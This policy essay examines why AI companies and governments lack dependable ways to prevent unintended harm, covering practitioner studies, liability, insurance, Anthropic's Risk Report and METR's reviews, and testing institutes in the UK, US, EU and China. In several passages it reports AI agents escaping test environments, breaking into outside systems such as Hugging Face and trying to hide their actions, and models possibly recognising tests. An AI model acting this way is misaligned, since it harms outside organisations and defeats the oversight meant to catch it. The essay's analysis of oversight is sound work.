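Of the 82 validated tools, 78% address the work of developers, 18% the work of organisational leaders and 10% the needs of affected communities. About 60% cover modelling and 54% cover data processing, but only 17% help anyone decide whether a system is worth building, the decision that matters most for integration harm. Of the validated tools, only the US Government Accountability Office's framework and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist cover every stage.

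### Practitioners' experience

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. It found progress. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of fairness toolkits, but studies since 2023 describe teams that use them regularly and have set procedures for fairness testing. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

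In more than 120 of the papers, even people assigned to prevent unintended harm from AI often lacked the training to do it well. Some tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other inputs. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Because fairness metrics conflict when base rates differ between groups, a company that calculates enough of them will often find one that makes its model look good.

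The tools are also a poor fit for many products. Most fairness toolkits check a model's predictions and offer little help with choosing the problem or labelling the data. Toolkits designed for classification lack ways to assess a chatbot that manipulates a user's emotions over a long conversation. Of the 161 papers, 19 proposed tools for a particular application, field or stage of development, many of them designed with practitioners.

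Support from management is uneven. More than 120 papers reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams often had to fit their checks into schedules that product managers or model developers had set, and some had time only for a superficial look at bias.

These figures count papers that mention a problem, so they do not show what share of companies has it. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which makes some of these tools, although they are frank about the tools' faults.

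The bigger gap is that 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show why people dislike a checklist, but not whether it prevents harm. To test that, a researcher could plant a fault in a model, give the checklist to a random half of the teams reviewing the model, and compare how many in each half found the fault. If 50% of teams would find it without the checklist and 70% with it, the researcher would need about 93 teams in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but workshops in this field average 12 participants. A convincing trial would therefore need several companies to let outsiders see how often their teams miss faults.

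### Missing science

One explanation is that nobody yet knows how to make dependable methods. This explanation fits language models and agents best. Tests of a practical size cannot rule out rare failures, and a mathematical proof requires an exact definition of harm, which nobody can write. Even measuring what a model can do is sometimes too hard. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 the evaluation group METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself.

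Finding the problems in many harmful systems required no new science. A simple tally would have exposed the faults in ETS's cheating detector, and an ordinary inspection was enough to find the errors in Arkansas's home care algorithm. Researchers also understand the mathematics of the common fairness metrics well. These cases lacked someone with the skill, the time and a reason to check.

### Who pays and who bears the harm

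Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that considers only its own costs will pay for a safeguard if:

cost of the safeguard < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm × share of the harm the company expects to pay for

Suppose a $40,000 test would remove a 1% chance of $10 million in harm to job applicants. The test would prevent $100,000 in expected harm, so it is worth its cost to society. But if the employer expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, the test saves the employer $10,000 on average, so skipping it is cheaper.

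Practitioners' accounts support this explanation. Deng and colleagues found that managers often resisted when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch, and became more willing when customers asked for it or a law required it. Privacy, which European law has backed with large fines since 2018, came first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities. Many European practitioners said they had learned about responsible AI through that law, though people may also care about privacy for other reasons.

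Legal pressure alone has not been enough. In finance, hiring and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the staff or expertise to do it. Adopting a requirement costs little, and it may satisfy a regulator who doesn't check whether the testing is done.

### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who was refused a bereavement discount after the airline's chatbot misinformed him. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. But the award was only about 812 Canadian dollars. Few people will bring a case over such a sum, so an airline could leave a similar fault in place at little cost.

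Suing an AI system's developer is harder than suing the company that uses the system. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday instead of the employers that had rejected him through its hiring platform. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes suppliers of defective software liable without proof of negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It could help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, but not an applicant rejected by a biased program.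 The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Insurance premiums could make companies pay now for the risk of future claims. If insurers charged less to cover well-tested systems, companies would recover the cost of testing sooner. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time.

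AI is hard to insure when many companies use the same model. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely receive more than 130. If all the clients use the same model and a single fault affects them all, the long-run average is the same, but one year in a hundred will have 10,000 claims, worth $1 billion, which is far more than premiums that cover an ordinary year could pay for.

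In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to offer specialist insurance that pays out if an AI system performs well below its initial level, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy depends on a trustworthy measurement of that initial level. Insurers therefore need the same dependable tests that their clients lack. Until some exist, insurers cannot easily create an incentive to develop them.

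### Competition and speed

Many practitioners blame commercial pressure for short deadlines and thin staffing, and the evidence on start-ups supports them. Deng and colleagues found that small firms, which have to release products quickly to survive, had even more trouble than large ones making time for bias checks. But small firms also have less money, so the studies can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of tight budgets.

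Competition pushes companies to improve what buyers can easily compare, such as price and features. Buyers can't easily see that a product fails once in 10,000 uses instead of once in 1,000, so a company that pays for the lower rate may struggle to charge for it. Better public measurements of failure rates would let careful companies win customers and weaken the competitive pressure to neglect reliability.

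The Arkansas agency, the UK government and Chicago's police also relied on systems that hurt people, though they did not compete for customers. The externality explains these cases better than competition does, because the people who lost care or visas had little power over the officials who chose the software.

### Divided responsibility

A model's developer often cannot see how people use it, and a company that builds a product on the model cannot see how the developer trained it. A firm checking a system for bias may need sensitive records that another firm holds. Deng and colleagues cite interviews by Cobbe and colleagues, who call this limited view an "accountability horizon".

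The cybersecurity tests that harmed outsiders show how such gaps arise, since neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the open internet connection. A contract could have made one of them responsible for checking it before every run.

Responsibility also becomes unclear within companies. Technical staff often struggle to explain test results to managers, and compliance staff struggle to turn policies into instructions that engineers can follow. Splitting a system between firms makes these problems worse, but this explanation has less evidence behind it than the others because few of the studies examined supply chains.

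For ordinary systems, the evidence suggests that companies lack dependable methods mainly because incentives are weak and trained people are scarce, and less because of gaps in the science. The lack is harder to explain at frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They employ leading experts, have a great deal of money and say that safety is central to their work.

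### Anthropic's case that its models are safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out an argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intended. The main steps are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
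3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The third step relies partly on alignment tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken the evidence from them. It also accepts that covert capabilities could be stronger than it thinks, or could change suddenly as models grow, and either would undermine the first step.

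In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

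Reassurance based on what a model cannot do is uncomfortable, because Anthropic and its competitors are working to remove those limits. Such conclusions have to be checked again for each stronger model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

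METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the use of AI to automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern may be genuine, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase risk. But competition then limits what the public can learn about safety, even when a company invites an evaluator.

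Outside scrutiny has helped uncover an incident that Anthropic missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its first search for break-ins, which used an AI agent, overlooked a set of test records. Staff found the fourth incident when they noticed those records while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

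### A dropped commitment and a delay

Anthropic once promised to slow or stop development unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the change among nine criticisms by Nathan Calvin. The others include deals for $500 billion in computing power and heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Chief executive Dario Amodei replied that the policy change gave the company flexibility it needed.

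On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatures show how widespread the distrust is, but they add no test results. The dropped promise is firmer evidence because anyone can compare the two versions of the policy.

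Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

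Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement.

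The delay may set Anthropic back six weeks against its rivals while giving the world two to three more days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and other companies have no duty to wait. If both figures are roughly right, a company that slows down alone loses a lot of ground for a small general benefit, which is the main reason not to rely on voluntary restraint. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes this model safer, but Anthropic would have to publish evidence of that.

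### The companies' reply

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", though he calls the danger that commercial competition could drive a race to the bottom "very real". When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and it resembles Deng and colleagues' finding that customer demand wins support for safety work, but the evidence for how strong the effect is comes mostly from Amodei's own account.

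Amodei also lists choices that cost Anthropic money, such as supporting SB 53 (California's frontier AI law) and delaying the release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that other considerations forced several of these decisions. Some of the listed choices, such as strict filters on biological questions, mainly prevent misuse and do little about unintended harm.

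Spending on safety work appears to be rising. According to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. The company has also begun to work with outside evaluators who will have access similar to an employee's. More effort should help where the science is missing, but METR objected to the quality of the evidence, which the number of researchers doesn't measure.

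Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants binding rules for frontier developers instead. OpenAI has also proposed ways to pace development, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses them alongside Amodei's. Companies that ask for regulation may hope to shape it in their favour, but the request is consistent with the evidence on incentives, since a rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being more careful than competitors.

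## Why governments lack dependable methods

A rule that binds every developer works only if officials can tell when someone has broken it. To enforce the rule, a government needs to know what companies are building. It also needs a valid test, the staff and computing power to run it, the legal power to act on the result, and enough time to act before the harm occurs.

In late 2026, no major government has all the legal powers, staff and tests it needs. The European Union has strong legal powers over general-purpose models but few people to use them. The UK has skilled testers, but they cannot require companies to give them access to a model. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but its testing centre is small and has stopped publishing. China can keep a chatbot off the market, but its tests focus on the content of the chatbot's answers.

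### Access by permission

Governments often learn about dangerous AI behaviour from the companies responsible. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, but only if developers cooperate. This arrangement proved fragile in 2026. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic paused both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The UK asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an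 exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with nationality checks, but SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* describes Mythos 5 as still limited to approved organisations.

In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute did, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute regained access in October after the UK's AI minister lobbied for it, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Butcher calls the original instruction an order and The Straits Times'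 *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) calls it a request, though the distinction made little practical difference to the British testers.

The American government had a security reason to control who could use models with strong hacking abilities. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence every government needs in a shared crisis.

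Testers can always download open-weight models, whose learned parameters are public. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that had to rely on open models would therefore find many dangers months after closed models first posed them.

The American government also depends on voluntary access. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government asks, but does not legally require, developers of certain powerful models to give it access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them.

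### Tests that outsiders cannot check

The June order focuses on a model's ability to attack computer systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the benchmark and the threshold are classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

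Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and avoids giving attackers a list of useful skills. The Federation's proposal would preserve it by having government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This check would take time, but it would separate the people who write the test from those who check its use.

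The secrecy has extended beyond test questions. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A test of hacking ability also misses much unintended harm. A model could score below the threshold and still misread X-rays from a new hospital or reject qualified applicants. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes another narrow test, DualChem, which is meant to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. Scale, which built the test, sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. These ties are a reason for someone else to check the benchmark, though they don't make it wrong.

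China has gone further than the others in setting a numerical pass mark. Its technical standard for public generative AI services calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In the main test, assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and inaccuracy. Companies submit their assessments to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can prevent a service from launching.

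China shows that a government can enforce a test without having a good measure of accidental harm. Its chatbot test gives companies a clear target, but a chatbot can pass while giving an unacceptable answer to one question in ten. Single questions also reveal little about an agent that works for hours with access to other people's computers.

### Staff, money and computing power

The table compares the three Western testing bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

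| Body | Known resources | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, before new funding | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 |
| US CAISSI | $10 million a year | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in the unit that evaluates and enforces | Can request access under the AI Act, with fines for refusal |

The American figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, which puts it at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. The British figure in the table is calculated from that ratio. The UK institute has said it has more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the institute gained an additional £120 million in October, but does not specify how many years the money covers.

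Testing for rare failures is expensive. If each run of a long agent task cost $10, the 30,000 runs needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $300,000 for one model on one kind of task. CAISSI's entire annual budget would pay for about 33 such tests.

CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. Its director was dismissed within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs CAISSI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that CAISSI would continue testing models internally but might not be able to share its findings. By August, members of Congress were asking why its public reports had stopped.

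Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Outsiders can't tell which is happening while the results remain private.

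In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISSI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a president to close or redirect the centre, but it would not by itself oblige companies to submit their models.

Eight think tanks have asked the European Commission to increase the AI Office unit's staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. AI Founders expects in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) that enforcement will rely on complaints rather than routine checks until then. New York's hiring law shows the weakness of that approach, since people rarely complain about software they don't know exists.

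National authorities, which will enforce most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems such as hiring programs and medical devices, are also behind. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. More staff at the AI Office would do little about a biased hiring program if the responsible national authority was not ready.

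### Europe's new powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and require a company to withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover. These powers took effect days after the Hugging Face break-in became public (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

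Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Its wider inquiries cover whether models run in environments they can't escape, how outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor their use.

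Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the agents harmed any organisations based in the EU.

### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

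These break-ins pose a legal difficulty because they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and some lawyers say it does not.

Their best argument is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did attack real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental internet connection fits that definition poorly.

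The Commission's best argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exclusion should also be harder to invoke for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it, so the Commission may have a stronger case over some of the break-ins than others. If the lawyers' broad reading prevails, an agent could damage a hospital's systems during a pre-release test without breaching the Act. Ordinary laws on negligence and computer misuse might still apply, but mostly after the damage is done.

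### British promises and American emergency powers

The UK has fewer legal powers than the EU. Labour promised in 2024 to bring in binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some AI safety regulations, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used these powers by October. The government has also announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The team could limit the damage from an escaped agent, but it would not give officials a way to stop an unsafe test.

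In June, the US government showed it could restrict a model almost overnight. But it used export controls, which exist to protect national security. They contain no measure of reliability or fairness and no published standard that a company could meet to have the restriction lifted. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto adviser, warned that restricting access to advanced models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

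After the summer's break-ins, Trump asked leading companies to practise "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor whether they do.

### Federal retreat on unequal outcomes

Federal policy has moved away from testing for unequal outcomes. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which cover unintended discrimination. The EEOC continued that policy when it voted to rescind the four-fifths rule.

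Supporters of looking only for intentional discrimination argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance their numbers by race, which can itself be discrimination. But most harmful bias in software is unintended, so officials who look only for intent may never examine a program like the one that unintentionally underestimated black patients' needs. People can still sue under Title VII, but they would have to obtain the evidence themselves.

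### State laws on discrimination and frontier models

Colorado tried to fill part of this gap with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027.

The new Colorado law relies on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. These resemble the complaint procedures that Hoffmann recommends for catching failures that tests miss. But the law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments, so companies have less reason to look for a problem before someone complains.

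Other states have focused on the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

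The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on how officials interpreted the agents' attempt to hide their actions.

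A broader definition that included serious unauthorised access would give states earlier warning. It would also produce more reports, so states would need staff to read them.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow many different rules, but removing state laws without a federal replacement would leave officials with even less information.

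### Lessons from medicines and aircraft

Other industries have stronger safety systems. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. A company must present evidence from clinical trials before it can sell a new drug, and the US Food and Drug Administration usually aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application. The June order gives officials up to 30 days with an AI model but no power to refuse its release.

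The comparison with medicines supports putting the burden of proof on the developer. It also shows the value of a defined use. A drug trial tests a particular dose for a particular disease, whereas a general-purpose model may both write code and advise patients. Approval for one task would be weak evidence about the other. The developer can also change the model after approval, while an approved pill stays the same.

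Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent some harm. The agents that broke into outside organisations did so during tests, and developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A licensing system would need to cover testing and internal use as well as sales.

Aircraft designers deal with rare failures better than AI developers do. They aim for a catastrophic failure rate below about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights could not confirm that rate, since the rule of three would require 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of individual parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

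AI developers can't yet calculate a system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts, as aircraft engineers do. They don't know the failure rate of each part of a neural network, and two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Running a second copy as a check therefore provides much less protection than installing a second aircraft part that fails independently of the first.

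Aviation's institutions are easier to copy than its mathematics. Investigators independent of the manufacturer examine crashes and publish their findings so that other companies can avoid the same fault. AI has no equivalent investigators with guaranteed access to logs and staff. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents, for example, depends on Anthropic's agreement.

Even aviation oversight can fail when a regulator relies too much on a company. American officials let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator would face the same danger if it had to rely on developers for its tests and experts.

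### Mandatory testing or regulatory capture

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would supply some of the powers that governments lack. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

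Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks calls this plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over billions of dollars in revenue, while a new competitor cannot. If established developers also supply the experts who write the tests, they may choose tests that their own models pass.

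The risk of capture is real, but it is mainly a reason to design the rules carefully. A law could exempt small developers, publish the criteria for choosing assessors, and pay those assessors from a common fund. Keeping the current system would not avoid capture either, because companies already decide which models governments may test and how much of the evidence the public may read.

Deciding when to block training is harder because officials cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have to judge it from its planned size, its training method and the behaviour of earlier models. Even after reading Anthropic's internal risk report, METR was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A government using similar methods could stop a harmless project or approve a dangerous one.

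Access and outside testing are therefore the better first step, because they would produce the evidence officials need to use a blocking power well. The case for granting that power now is that AI abilities may advance faster than the tests, and a government that waited for good evidence might have no legal way to act on it. A temporary power to halt training, with a published reason and quick court review, would reduce the harm from a mistaken block.

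### Institutional reform and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on these improvements. They therefore want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

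Preventing many of the ordinary failures did not require predicting the next frontier model. Arkansas needed a working way for people to challenge the hours of care they were allotted, and the UK government needed officials who would question a cheating detector that flagged nearly everyone. Better complaint procedures and more skilled officials would also help with future systems.

Resilience would have helped with the break-ins too, because some of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions and better monitoring might have limited the damage. But resilience would not have stopped Anthropic from running an agent in a badly isolated environment, and many small organisations can't afford strong defences. Making each potential victim pay for protection also leaves the developer with the weak incentive that caused much of the problem. Governments therefore have reason both to build resilience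 and to impose duties on developers.

### International declarations

A developer in one country can cause harm in another, so national rules leave gaps. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway and supported by the EU, want an international body to monitor AI safety, but that the American government opposes international regulation because it fears the effect on innovation. The UK plans to seek common safety standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

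On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory could decide that testing was inappropriate for its newest model and still claim to have kept its promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

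Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request is not binding, and the timetable is very ambitious. The EU took more than three years to adopt its AI Act after it was proposed, although its members already shared a parliament, a court and a lawmaking process. A narrower agreement to report serious incidents and let one another's institutes test new models would be easier to reach in a year, but the dispute over British access shows that even this would be a substantial change.
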